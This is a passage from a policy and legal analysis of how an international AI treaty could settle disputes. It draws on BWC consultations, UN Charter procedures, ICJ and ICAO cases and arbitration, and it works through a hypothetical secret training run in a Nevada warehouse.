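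Experts disagree about whether the UN procedures covered by the shared clause include the Security Council. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that they could. The arms control specialist Jozef Goldblat argued in 1972 that they do not, as Zanders recounts. Goldblat's reading fits the text better, but the answer matters little, since Article VI of the BWC provides separately for complaints to the Council and any UN member can already bring a threat to peace before it.

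The clause is more useful for reaching other parts of the UN. The General Assembly can debate a problem and recommend a solution, and UN agencies can lend laboratories and specialists. The Secretary-General can mediate, and can also investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons under a mechanism that the Assembly requested in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed in 1988.

This mechanism can be slow. After Syria requested an investigation in March 2013, the UN and the Syrian government argued about access for almost five months, and the inspectors did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team was already nearby, and it confirmed the use of sarin within four weeks. But the mechanism covers the use of weapons and not their development, so an AI version with the same limit could not be used to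 investigate a secret training run.

The clause does not oblige a party to take a problem to the UN, accept a mediator or admit investigators, because its sentence on UN procedures uses the word "may". Its reference to the Charter also limits UN organs to their usual powers.

The BWC's parties have filled in some details of Article V at their review conferences. The UN Office at Geneva traces the right to request a consultative meeting to the first conference, in 1980. The 1991 conference set a timetable of an informal meeting within 30 days of a request and a formal one within 60. In 2006 the parties reaffirmed that an accused state should give "a specific, timely response", in a text reproduced in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011). These texts can help interpret Article V, but "should" is weak, and the parties set no deadline for the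 response.

### Articles 33 to 36 of the Charter

Chapter VI of the UN Charter deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, and its first four articles apply whether or not a treaty mentions them. Article 33 covers disputes that are likely to endanger international peace if they continue. The parties must first seek a solution by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional arrangements or other peaceful means of their choice. Neither side can insist on its preferred method, but the Security Council can call on them to seek a solution by such means.

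"Enquiry" means neutral fact-finding, and it has worked between states close to war. In October 1904 a Russian fleet in the North Sea fired on British fishing boats it had mistaken for Japanese torpedo boats. Five admirals from different countries investigated and found that no torpedo boats had been there. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. In 1946, after Greece accused its northern neighbours of arming rebels, the Council used this power to send a commission with one member from each Council state. The Soviet and Polish members rejected the majority's conclusions, Soviet vetoes prevented further action, and the matter moved to the General Assembly. Lawyers disagree about whether a state must admit investigators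 whom the Council sends under Article 34 alone.

Article 35 lets any UN member bring such a dispute or situation, even one it is not involved in, to the Council or the Assembly. Brazil could therefore raise a suspected training run in the United States without having joined any AI treaty. A state outside the UN can bring only a dispute to which it is a party, and must first accept the Charter's obligations of peaceful settlement for that dispute. Under Article 36, the Council can recommend a settlement procedure at any stage. It should consider any procedure the parties have already adopted and the general rule that legal disputes should go to the ICJ.

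Article XII of Miotti's compute-cap draft relies on Article 33 of the UN Charter for all dispute settlement. Parties that disagree over how to interpret or apply the treaty "shall consult together" to settle the dispute by negotiation or by other peaceful means of their choice, in accordance with Article 33. The wording closely follows Article 11(1) of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Article 11(2) of that treaty also lets the meeting of its parties offer help, urge the disputants to start a procedure and recommend a time limit. Miotti's draft has no equivalent, although it already provides for an annual conference that could do this.

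Article XII is broader than Article 33 in that it covers any dispute about the treaty, not only those that endanger peace. But it still requires a dispute, which the Marshall Islands failed to show in its nuclear cases, and a suspicion may not amount to one. A government that asked about an unexplained data centre might be told that there was no dispute yet to consult about. If the article covered "any problems", the phrase used in the BWC, it would avoid this difficulty.

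Miotti's Article VIII adds a hotline between leaders for AI-related threats to global security. It also obliges parties to report suspected non-compliance, but does not say who should receive the report. Neither this article nor any other explicitly requires a party to answer another's questions. The closest provision is Article IV, in which parties agree to share, in good faith, information on the monitoring of AI. A leader who used the hotline to ask about a suspicious site could therefore receive a promise to look into it and nothing further.

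### Cuba's complaint in 1997

The BWC's parties have held only two formal consultative meetings. The first concerned a US anti-drug aircraft that flew over Cuba, with permission, on 21 October 1996. Cuba reported that the plane had released a cloud of smoke. In December, Cuba discovered an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-destroying insect, and asked the United States for an explanation.

The American reply did not satisfy Cuba. According to Zanders, Cuba then went to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the Secretary-General and the UN Disarmament Commission, but none of this led to an investigation. The US State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June 1997 Cuba asked Russia, one of the BWC's three depositaries, to convene a meeting.

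The meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August under British ambassador Ian Soutar. UNIDIR reports that Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their arguments. A news report reproduced by FAS quotes Soutar as saying that the flight and the infestation had both clearly occurred, but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them.

The delegates also disagreed about what Article V required. The BWC *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some considered the duty to consult and cooperate fulfilled once the meeting had taken place, while others thought there had not been enough time to resolve the matter. The second group had the better argument, because the parties undertake to cooperate "in solving" problems, which requires more than attending a meeting, though it does not require them to succeed.

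As a compromise, states could send written observations by 27 September. Twelve did so by Zanders's count, and thirteen by UNIDIR's. On 15 December Soutar reported that a definitive conclusion had not been possible because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. Cuba had asked for an investigation, which the United States opposed, saying it had already explained the flight. Neither side took the matter further.

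### Russia's complaint in 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that the United States was funding military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. It raised this three times in the Security Council before sending questions to Washington on 13 June, with a ten-day deadline. The United States replied on time that the attached documents were almost unreadable, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and, on 29 June, requested a formal meeting.

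The meeting opened 58 days later, within the 60-day limit, but only for procedural business. The parties began to hear Russia's case on 5 September, after 68 days. *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos's chapter in the SIPRI Yearbook on arms control, summarises the four issues Russia raised: an American patent, the pathogen collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone with spraying equipment, and US funding for the laboratories. The United States and Ukraine answered in statements and technical presentations.

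The meeting was private, but states published more than 70 of its working papers. Lentzos found from these that only Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine had violated the convention. Eight other states, including China, Cuba and Iran, supported the consultation or thought that questions remained. Forty-two rejected the allegations, 12 took no side and 25 have no published statement. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records in one line that the participants reached no consensus on the outcome.

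Russia does not seem to have expected a different result. According to Zanders, its delegation was already collecting support for a statement deploring the outcome on the first day of the hearing, and it kept raising new issues as the others answered the earlier ones. Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations and relies partly on private conversations with diplomats, so this account comes from one side. The published statements that Lentzos counted also show that Russia had little support.

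Russia then became the first state to use Article VI of the BWC, which lets a party complain to the Security Council if it "finds" another party in breach. The complaint should include all possible evidence, and every party undertakes to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia complained on 24 October and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members that would report by 30 November. It resembled the 1946 commission on Greece. The draft resolution did not explain how the commission would work or who would chair it.

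On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution, which needed nine votes to pass. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained, as they had agreed beforehand. Some of them wanted to avoid setting a precedent, and several said after the vote that a complainant that has already failed to convince the BWC's parties should bring new evidence.

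Zanders argues that the vote was procedural, which would mean that no permanent member could have vetoed the investigation. The argument relies partly on the Council president's announcement that the draft had failed to obtain the required number of votes. This is weak evidence, because presidents normally use that phrase for any draft with fewer than nine votes. A 1959 precedent supports the argument better. The Council treated sending a subcommittee to Laos as procedural and overrode a Soviet vote against it. The question will matter if a future complaint receives nine votes.

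### Whether fact-finders would have helped

Both meetings followed the agreed procedure, but neither settled anything. A pessimist could conclude that consultation between hostile governments is pointless. Goldblat had warned in 1972 that direct consultation is redundant between friendly nations and "inoperative when allegations of breaches are made by countries at war".

The meetings' decision rule also made failure almost certain. Every participant, including the accuser and the accused, had to consent to any conclusion, so better evidence could not have led to one unless it had persuaded both. The expert committee under the Environmental Modification Convention could at least have reported the facts over their objections.

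An older case gives stronger evidence that the BWC needed fact-finders. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow under Article V, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Washington could not check this explanation, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. When outside scientists could finally investigate, they found what inspectors could have discovered in 1979, that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

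Specialists might also have made progress in the Cuban case. Zanders points out that the United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis to trace the insects' origin. Soutar himself drew this lesson in December 1997, and urged the parties to complete the protocol they were negotiating to strengthen the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001.

An inspectorate would probably not have changed Russia's position in 2022. France, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Council that Russia would reject any finding it disliked. But the UN disarmament office had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, so governments had only the disputing states' evidence and what they could find out themselves. A neutral report could have helped the 37 states that took no side or published nothing. Even then, inspectors could not have relied on documents or samples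 from laboratories that Russian troops had occupied for months.

The chemical weapons regime shows the limits of fact-finding. In 2020 the OPCW confirmed that a Novichok-type nerve agent had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In October 2021, 45 states used the consultation procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning. Russia replied within the ten days allowed, mostly with questions of its own. Consultation did not make the suspected government explain who had used the poison.

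On this evidence, consultation between adversaries fails when nobody can check the answers, and being able to check them may not be enough to make it succeed. Fact-finding should work fairly well for AI disputes about physical things, such as the number of chips in a building or the electricity it uses. Inspectors would find it much harder to settle a dispute about what a finished model can do.

The BWC's parties are trying again through a working group that can meet for up to 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026. The group's subjects include compliance and verification, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. But the group works by consensus, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), so Russia or the United States can block any agreement.

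### A secret training run, day by day

The Nevada warehouse where China suspects chips are hidden is a useful test of the Coalition draft's consultation procedure. If it held 5,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, an illegal training run that started when China sent its notice would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just under six days.

Under Article XI, China sends its concern to the United States and shares it with the Director-General and the Executive Council. The United States must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The text does not specify whether the five days start at the notice or at the acknowledgment. If they start at the acknowledgment, the clarification could arrive six and a half days after the notice, when the run would already have crossed the limit.

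If the answer does not resolve the matter, China can ask the Executive Council for help. The council can share information, have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution, but the article sets no deadline for these steps. If the United States agreed to an inspection on the fifth day, it would have to admit inspectors by the sixth. If it refused, it could also block the council from ordering an inspection.

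The Chemical Weapons Convention's written procedure is slower. A party can question another directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours. The accused state has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask for more or have the Director-General set up a group of experts. If the matter is unresolved after 60 days, the party can request a special session of the conference of all the parties.

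| | Coalition draft | Chemical Weapons Convention, through its council |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Accused state acknowledges within 36 hours | Council forwards the request within 24 hours |
| Answer due | 5 days after the notice, on the stricter reading | 10 days after the accused state receives the request |
| Computation completed by then | about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | up to about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
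| If the answer is inadequate | Executive Council, with no deadline | Experts or further questions; conference session after 60 days |

The chemical convention requires a state that receives a direct request to provide enough information to answer the concern and to explain how that information resolves it. The Coalition draft requires only "clarification", so the United States could reply on time that the warehouse stores military equipment and that it has nothing to add. The draft should restore the chemical convention's requirement and list what an answer about a suspected cluster must include, such as electricity records, recent photographs and the serial numbers of any AI chips.

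A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection without waiting for an answer from the other state. Inspectors could be inside the site's perimeter about five days after that state received notice of their arrival, and the Coalition draft allows the same amount of time for a letter. Article X of the draft also appears to let a party skip consultation, but the accused state may have a vote on the council.

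Neither procedure is fast enough to stop the run in Nevada. Scher and colleagues cut the chemical convention's ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they accept that even five may be too long. The commentary on the Agency draft, in *Article XI Dispute Resolution* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the same deadline with the same caveat. But if the deadline were only 24 hours, even an honest government would probably send an empty reply, because it has to find the building's owner, send someone to look and decide which military secrets it can reveal.

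The five-day deadline makes more sense as a way of restraining the accuser. Scher and colleagues hope that the procedure is quick enough for parties to wait for a ruling before resorting to sabotage or military action. Governments have much less reason to wait for a council with no deadline, so the drafters should give the council one as well.

A temporary freeze would do more than a shorter deadline. During the five days, the accused state could be required to keep any AI chips at the suspected site switched off, preserve all records and prevent data from leaving. This would extend the *Pulp Mills* rule, which bars building during negotiations, to computing. Because a rival could otherwise shut down a competitor's data centres by asking questions about them, the freeze should apply only to undeclared sites. A government that says a warehouse contains no AI chips would have little reason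 to object to a requirement that any chips there stay off.

### With no standing body

Under the compute-cap draft, China would have no director-general to notify and no council to ask for help until the parties created an agency. It could call the White House on the hotline, consult under Article XII or go to the Security Council. Before the other parties could meet to hear its evidence, they would have to decide who could call a meeting, who would chair it and whether the public could attend.

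The BWC's parties faced these questions in 2022, even though they had a 1997 precedent, three depositaries and a small support unit. A month beforehand, UNIDIR warned that the meeting had no budget, that dates and rooms in Geneva were hard to find, and that it was unclear who would chair. The parties eventually borrowed the rules of procedure from their last review conference. If an AI meeting also took 68 days to hear the first evidence, the chips in Nevada could by then have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twelve times the limit in both the Coalition draft and Miotti's.

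The existing UN forums on AI would not fill the gap. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days a year and does not negotiate (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). It received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Scientific Panel has no mandate to investigate a particular country. The General Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to keep a list of computing specialists who could travel at short notice, as it did for chemical and biological weapons, but the specialists would still need American permission to enter Nevada.

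Parties to an AI treaty could avoid most of the improvisation by agreeing on an annex before one party accuses another. The expert committee under the Environmental Modification Convention is a good starting point, since any party can request it and no party can veto its report. An AI version would need to meet within two or three days instead of a month, probably by video at first. It would therefore need experts whom governments had already appointed, a secure way to share evidence and enough money for the first visit.

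## Who decides a dispute: council, arbitrators or the International Court of Justice

When consultation fails, a treaty can leave the two governments to keep arguing, or it can let a council of other governments, a panel of arbitrators or the ICJ decide. States usually consent to this by joining a treaty with a disputes clause, but consent is not always enough. The ICJ dismissed cases brought by Georgia and the Marshall Islands because of what each had failed to do before suing, without ruling on the merits.

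### What counts as a dispute

In 1924 the ICJ's predecessor defined a dispute as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", or a conflict of legal views or interests. One state has to make a claim and the other has to oppose it. Silence can count as opposition if the claim called for an answer.

Georgia sued Russia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 12 August 2008, during their short war over South Ossetia, and accused it of ethnic cleansing. It relied on the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, under which a dispute can go to the Court if it is "not settled by negotiation". According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 April 2011* (2011), Georgia's earlier complaints had concerned other matters, such as Russia's use of force, or had blamed the separatists. A dispute with Russia about racial discrimination arose only on 9 August, which left three days to negotiate.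 Georgia accused Russia at a press briefing and in the Security Council, and Russia rejected the accusations. The judges held that such exchanges show a dispute exists but are not negotiation, which requires at least "a genuine attempt" by one side to discuss a settlement. They dismissed the case by ten votes to six.

Five of the six dissenters, including Owada and Simma, called the majority's approach excessively formalistic in their *Joint dissenting opinion*. They thought the condition was met where talks had no reasonable prospect of success. On the day Georgia sued, Russia's foreign minister had said he did not think Russia would even speak with Georgia's president. The dissenters were more realistic about states at war, but the majority's rule is easy to satisfy. A letter from Georgia proposing talks on the treatment of ethnic Georgians, followed by a refusal from Russia, would probably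 have been enough.

The Marshall Islands could sue Britain without negotiating first because both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general declarations. It lost because the Court found that no dispute existed when it filed the case. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or must have known, that the other state opposed its views. The islands' most pointed statement was that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations, but their delegate made it at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend, and did not specify what Britain had done wrong. Judge Crawford observed, in a dissent published by the ICJ, that the Court had never before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed on the day of filing.

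The Court has since applied the test more leniently. Gambia sent Myanmar a note about the treatment of its Rohingya minority a month before suing in 2019, and in 2022 the judges inferred a dispute partly from Myanmar's failure to reply.

A government that may later want to sue over AI should therefore put its claim in writing early. If China suspected the warehouse in Nevada, its letter should identify the site, name the article it believes the United States has broken, and propose talks by a certain date. A notice under Article XI of the Coalition draft raises only a "concern", so China should add the legal claim. A speech at the Global Dialogue about unnamed countries hiding chips would not help it bring a case.

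### A council of governments

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is the best-tested example of a political body that decides disputes. Article 84 of ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets the 36-state Council decide any disagreement about the convention that the parties cannot settle by negotiation. A Council member may not vote on its own dispute. The loser can appeal to arbitrators accepted by both sides or to the ICJ.

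In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to its aircraft. Qatar complained to the Council that October. The four states replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged breaches of other agreements. They called the closure a lawful countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. They argued that an aviation body had no authority to judge that dispute. The Council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and they appealed.

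The Court unanimously dismissed the appeal, as the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) records. It held that the Council keeps jurisdiction over a disagreement about aviation rules even if the disagreement is part of a wider dispute or a state may raise countermeasures as a defence. The Council may consider matters outside aviation to the extent needed to decide the case. The Court also accepted Qatar's requests to ICAO itself as a genuine attempt to negotiate. A case note in the American Journal of International Law, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*, describes a second judgment of the same day, under a related treaty on air transit, as nearly identical.

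Both points would help an AI body. A government that expelled inspectors could not stop the body's council from hearing the complaint just by calling the expulsion a countermeasure against chip export controls. A state that had already raised the matter in the council's meetings would have a good argument that it had tried to negotiate.

In its judgment, the Court observed that the Council's members represent governments and do not act independently, so Article 84 does not make the Council a judicial institution in the proper sense. Judge Gevorgian added that the members follow their governments' instructions. The Court also advised the Council to give reasons for its decisions in future, because judges cannot easily review an unexplained vote.

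In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands started a case against Russia before the Council over the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken the convention. According to ICAO, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The Council issued its reasons on 30 June. AP (2025) reported that Russia appealed to the ICJ in September "on all grounds", including jurisdiction, facts and procedure.

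Russia argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply to what states do in armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves their "freedom of action" in war. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano 2026) argues in reply that a state should not benefit from such a clause in a war it started illegally, but concedes that this would be hard to apply to the fighting of 2014. An AI council would face a similar argument whenever the suspect chips belonged to an army. The AI treaty should therefore state whether it covers military computing.

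Russia also objects to the Council itself. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports that the Russian foreign ministry called the members mere representatives of states who had ruled without properly studying the evidence. The claim about the evidence is self-serving, but the description of the members is close to what the Court wrote in 2020. Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026 and was still pursuing the appeal in November, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, such an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court rules.

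The Coalition draft leaves disputes to a political council, with no appeal. Under Article XI, if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The article does not mention a court or arbitrator. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that parties are "encouraged to refer cases to the International Court of Justice as appropriate", but they may only be describing the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the article.

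Because the Executive Council works by consensus, an accused United States or China would vote on its own case. Larger bodies can prevent this by following an old rule that excludes the parties' votes. In 1925 the ICJ's predecessor advised that the League of Nations' council had to decide the border between Turkey and British-run Iraq unanimously, but without counting the votes of Britain and Turkey. In a council of two, excluding the accused would leave the accuser as the only judge. No voting rule can make such a council a fair judge between its two members, so an outsider needs to decide their disputes. The Agency draft could adopt ICAO's rule, which bars parties to a dispute from voting on it, because thirteen members of its council would remain.

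### Arbitrators

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets either the agency or the inspected state demand arbitration. Each names one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chair. If either side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, either can ask the President of the ICJ to appoint one. Two of the three arbitrators can decide the case, and their decision is binding.

The clause excludes the most important decision from arbitration. If the agency's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material to weapons, the state cannot challenge that finding, or any action the Board bases on it, before arbitrators. They could decide whether inspectors may enter a particular building, but could not cancel the finding. Another clause lets the Board demand urgent action from the state even while a dispute procedure is under way. Without these two rules,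 a state hiding material could use arbitration to delay the Board's action by a year.

The scope of the exclusion is less clear. Fisher (2023) lists the use of arbitration for alleged violations among the open questions about safeguards, and argues that lawyers must read each state's agreement with the agency alongside the agency's Statute. The Statute uses the term "non-compliance", while the exclusion covers a finding of inability to verify. A state could therefore argue that arbitrators may review a finding of non-compliance, though no state is known to have done so.

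Copying the exclusion into an AI treaty could shield shutdown orders from challenge. Under the Coalition draft, an order to switch off a cluster that inspectors cannot verify depends on almost the same finding that the nuclear clause protects from review, but the order's consequences for the owner are immediate and expensive. It would be better to let the order take effect at once and allow arbitrators to review it within a month.

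Arbitration would suit AI disputes in other ways. The parties can appoint arbitrators who understand chips. They can also keep the proceedings confidential, whereas ICJ hearings are normally public. Confidentiality matters when the evidence consists of spy satellite images or a company's training code.

### The Court, and who has accepted it

Treaties that mention the ICJ differ on whether a state can take another there unilaterally. Article XVII of the IAEA's Statute, as reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, provides that any dispute about the Statute that negotiation does not settle "shall be referred" to the Court, unless the parties agree on another method. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a referral only by mutual consent. Under *CWC Treaty Article 14*, the OPCW's Executive Council can also offer its help, call on the states to start a procedure of their choice and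 recommend a time limit, but an accused state can decline all of these.

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the IAEA, so the stronger clause applies to them. However, it covers only disputes about the IAEA Statute, and most disputes about inspections arise under separate safeguards agreements. No state is known to have brought a case under the clause.

A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in general by a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute. About 75 states have done so, but the three that matter most for AI, the United States, China and Russia, have no declaration in force. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The government in Beijing has not recognised the declaration that the Republic of China made in 1946, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one. Of the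 Security Council's permanent members, only Britain has a declaration in force. After the Marshall Islands case, Britain amended it to require six months' notice of a claim and to exclude most claims about nuclear disarmament.

A narrow clause has somewhat better prospects. All three states accept the ICJ as an appeal court for ICAO disputes, and Iran used that route against the United States in 1989, after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. The two settled in 1996. But governments tend to withdraw from the Court's jurisdiction when they lose. In 2005 the United States left an optional protocol that let the Court decide disputes about consular rights, after losing cases brought by Germany and Mexico. A court clause is more likely to last if it is in the treaty itself, because a state then cannot drop it without leaving the treaty.

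The Council of Europe's AI convention requires much less. Under Article 29, parties to a dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which can include help from the Conference of the Parties. Neither side can force the other before a judge. A clause naming the ICJ would have suited the convention poorly, because only states can be parties to cases there and the EU, the first to ratify the convention, is not a state. EU members must also bring disputes about EU law to the EU's own court, which ruled against Ireland in 2006 for taking Britain to arbitration over a nuclear plant. The drafters could still have offered arbitration, as the UN's law of the sea convention does, for disputes with non-EU parties.

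### When the body itself is a party

An oversight body and a member state can disagree over the body's premises, inspectors or right to information. Like the EU, the body cannot sue or be sued at the ICJ. The usual alternative is an advisory opinion. Under Article 96 of the Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the Court for an opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions arising within the scope of their activities.

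Some treaties make an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice the standard way to settle a dispute. Under Section 34 of the IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities, a dispute between the agency and a member must go to the Court for an opinion unless they agree on another method (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975). The dispute over Cumaraswamy's immunity went to the Court in the same way under the UN's own convention. An agency can also request an opinion on a treaty it oversees. The International Labour Organization, for example, has asked whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike (ICJ, 2025).

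The General Assembly can also ask the Court for an opinion on whether a state must take part in arbitration it has promised. In December 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had an observer mission at the UN in New York. The UN's 1947 Headquarters Agreement with the United States sends unsettled disputes to three arbitrators, and the Secretary-General asked for arbitration. The United States replied that there was no dispute yet, because it had not enforced the law, and later that arbitration would serve no useful purpose. On 2 March 1988 the General Assembly asked the Court whether the United States had to take part.

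On 26 April 1988, the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that the United States had to arbitrate its dispute with the UN over a law requiring the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission in New York. The Court found that a dispute existed even before anyone closed the mission, because the two sides held opposite views about the UN Headquarters Agreement. The arbitration never took place, because an American judge ruled in June that the law did not apply to the mission and the government did not appeal. An AI oversight body with an arbitration clause could use the opinion against a host state that had passed a law to expel its staff but had not yet enforced it.

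The limits of the procedure became clear when the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, including the WHO's constitution. In July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare hospitals for them. But it reasoned that those effects are the same whether or not the attack is legal, so the question of legality fell outside the agency's work. The WHO's request remains the only one for an advisory opinion that the Court has turned down. The Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly on the same day.

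An AI body would therefore need a link to the UN, the Assembly's authorisation and a question about its own work before it could ask the Court for an advisory opinion. It would not have to become a specialised agency, because the Assembly authorised the IAEA in 1957 without that status. The founding treaty should specify which organ can make a request, and by what majority, so that the accused state cannot block a request. The body could then ask whether a party must admit inspectors to chips that the party rents to a foreign company, but probably not whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

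Without a link to the UN, neither WAICO nor the Coalition draft's technical body could ask the International Court of Justice directly for an advisory opinion. The General Assembly can request one on behalf of the Scientific Panel, which it created. An opinion would not bind the member state concerned unless that state had agreed in advance to treat it as decisive.

The International Law Commission has been trying to improve these arrangements since 2022, with the Austrian lawyer August Reinisch leading the work. By the end of its 2024 session it had provisionally adopted six draft guidelines. The guidelines, which will not be binding when finished, recommend that states and organisations make arbitration and courts more widely available for their disputes, with independent judges and a fair procedure. In 2025 Reinisch turned to disputes between organisations and private parties, such as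 staff and contractors.

Private disputes matter to an inspectorate because its immunity prevents employees from suing it in national courts. At the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague, a three-member board advises on staff complaints and the Secretary-General decides them, but since 2016 employees have been able to challenge the decision before an outside arbitrator (PCA, 2025). An AI inspector who lost her job because a powerful member state disliked her report would need at least that much protection.

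### Whether judges are too slow for AI

An illegal training run can finish in a week, while international cases often last years, though the length of a case depends heavily on what the judges have to decide.

| Case | What the judges or council decided | Time from request or filing |
|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand* (1999) | Interim order | 1 day |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | Interim order | 18 days |
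| *M/V Saiga* (1997), Law of the Sea Tribunal | Release of a detained ship | 21 days |
| UN Headquarters Agreement (1988) | Advisory opinion | 55 days |
| *Georgia v. Russia* (2008) | Interim order | 62 days |
| *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016) | No jurisdiction | 2 years 5 months |
| *Georgia v. Russia* (2011) | No jurisdiction | 2 years 7 months |
| Qatar's aviation case (2020) | Council may hear the case, after appeal | 2 years 8 months |
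| MH17 (2025) | Council's decision, now under appeal | 3 years 3 months |
| *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) | Final judgment | 3 years 10 months |

Much of the delay comes from arguments about jurisdiction. The case over the Ukrainian airliner that Iran's forces shot down in 2020 is typical. According to Iran's application to the Court (Iran, 2025), the ICAO Council gave it twelve weeks to file a defence and then three more. Iran instead objected to the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and appealed to the Court in April 2025. The Court has since extended the deadlines for the later written arguments, as its page *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* shows. A clause that clearly defined each body's jurisdiction would save more time than asking judges to work faster.

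The ICJ can act most quickly by ordering provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. It needs to find only that it appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In *LaGrand* it ordered them within a day, without a hearing, because an execution was hours away.

Even after only eighteen days, an order would come too late to stop the run in Nevada. By then 5,000 H100 chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the Coalition draft's limit. The order could still require the United States to preserve the computer logs and to keep the finished model switched off and uncopied. But states do not always obey such orders. The United States carried out the execution in *LaGrand*, and Russia ignored the 2022 order to halt its invasion of Ukraine, as International Intrigue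 notes. Orders can also lapse, as Georgia's did when the Court found that it had no jurisdiction.

Arbitrators can work faster because the parties set the timetable. Sudan's government and the southern rebel movement agreed on a fast procedure for their dispute over the boundaries of the Abyei region, and the tribunal ruled in July 2009, less than nine months after its members took office. At each Olympic Games, arbitrators stationed in the host city aim to decide cases within 24 hours. In Beijing in February 2022, they needed about three days to decide whether the Russian skater Kamila Valieva could compete after a positive drug test. They could do this because they were already there, the rules existed and the question was narrow, as they left for later whether she had broken the doping rules.

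An AI treaty could copy that division of labour. The parties would appoint a standing list of engineers and lawyers with security clearance, and three of them would take up any complaint within a day. They would rule only on temporary measures, such as whether the chips in a suspected building must stay off and who keeps the logs, and an appeal would not suspend their orders. Questions about how to interpret the treaty, such as whether several merged models count as one training run, could go to the ICJ or a full arbitration. A three-year wait for those answers is tolerable because they will govern every later case, provided that the temporary order remains in force.

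The United States and China are more likely to accept a panel of this kind than the ICJ, since they would help choose its members and could limit its powers. They would have to agree to it before a dispute arose, because a state that has already been accused gains from delaying a ruling.

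## From a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council

When a state refuses inspectors or hides what they are looking for, an oversight body normally responds in stages. Its staff report the facts, a governing organ decides whether they amount to a breach, and the body applies whatever penalties its own treaty allows. It can also report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on any country. Most of these steps need a vote. After its 2025 finding against Iran, the IAEA took almost fifteen months to report the country to the Council.

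### What the IAEA must report

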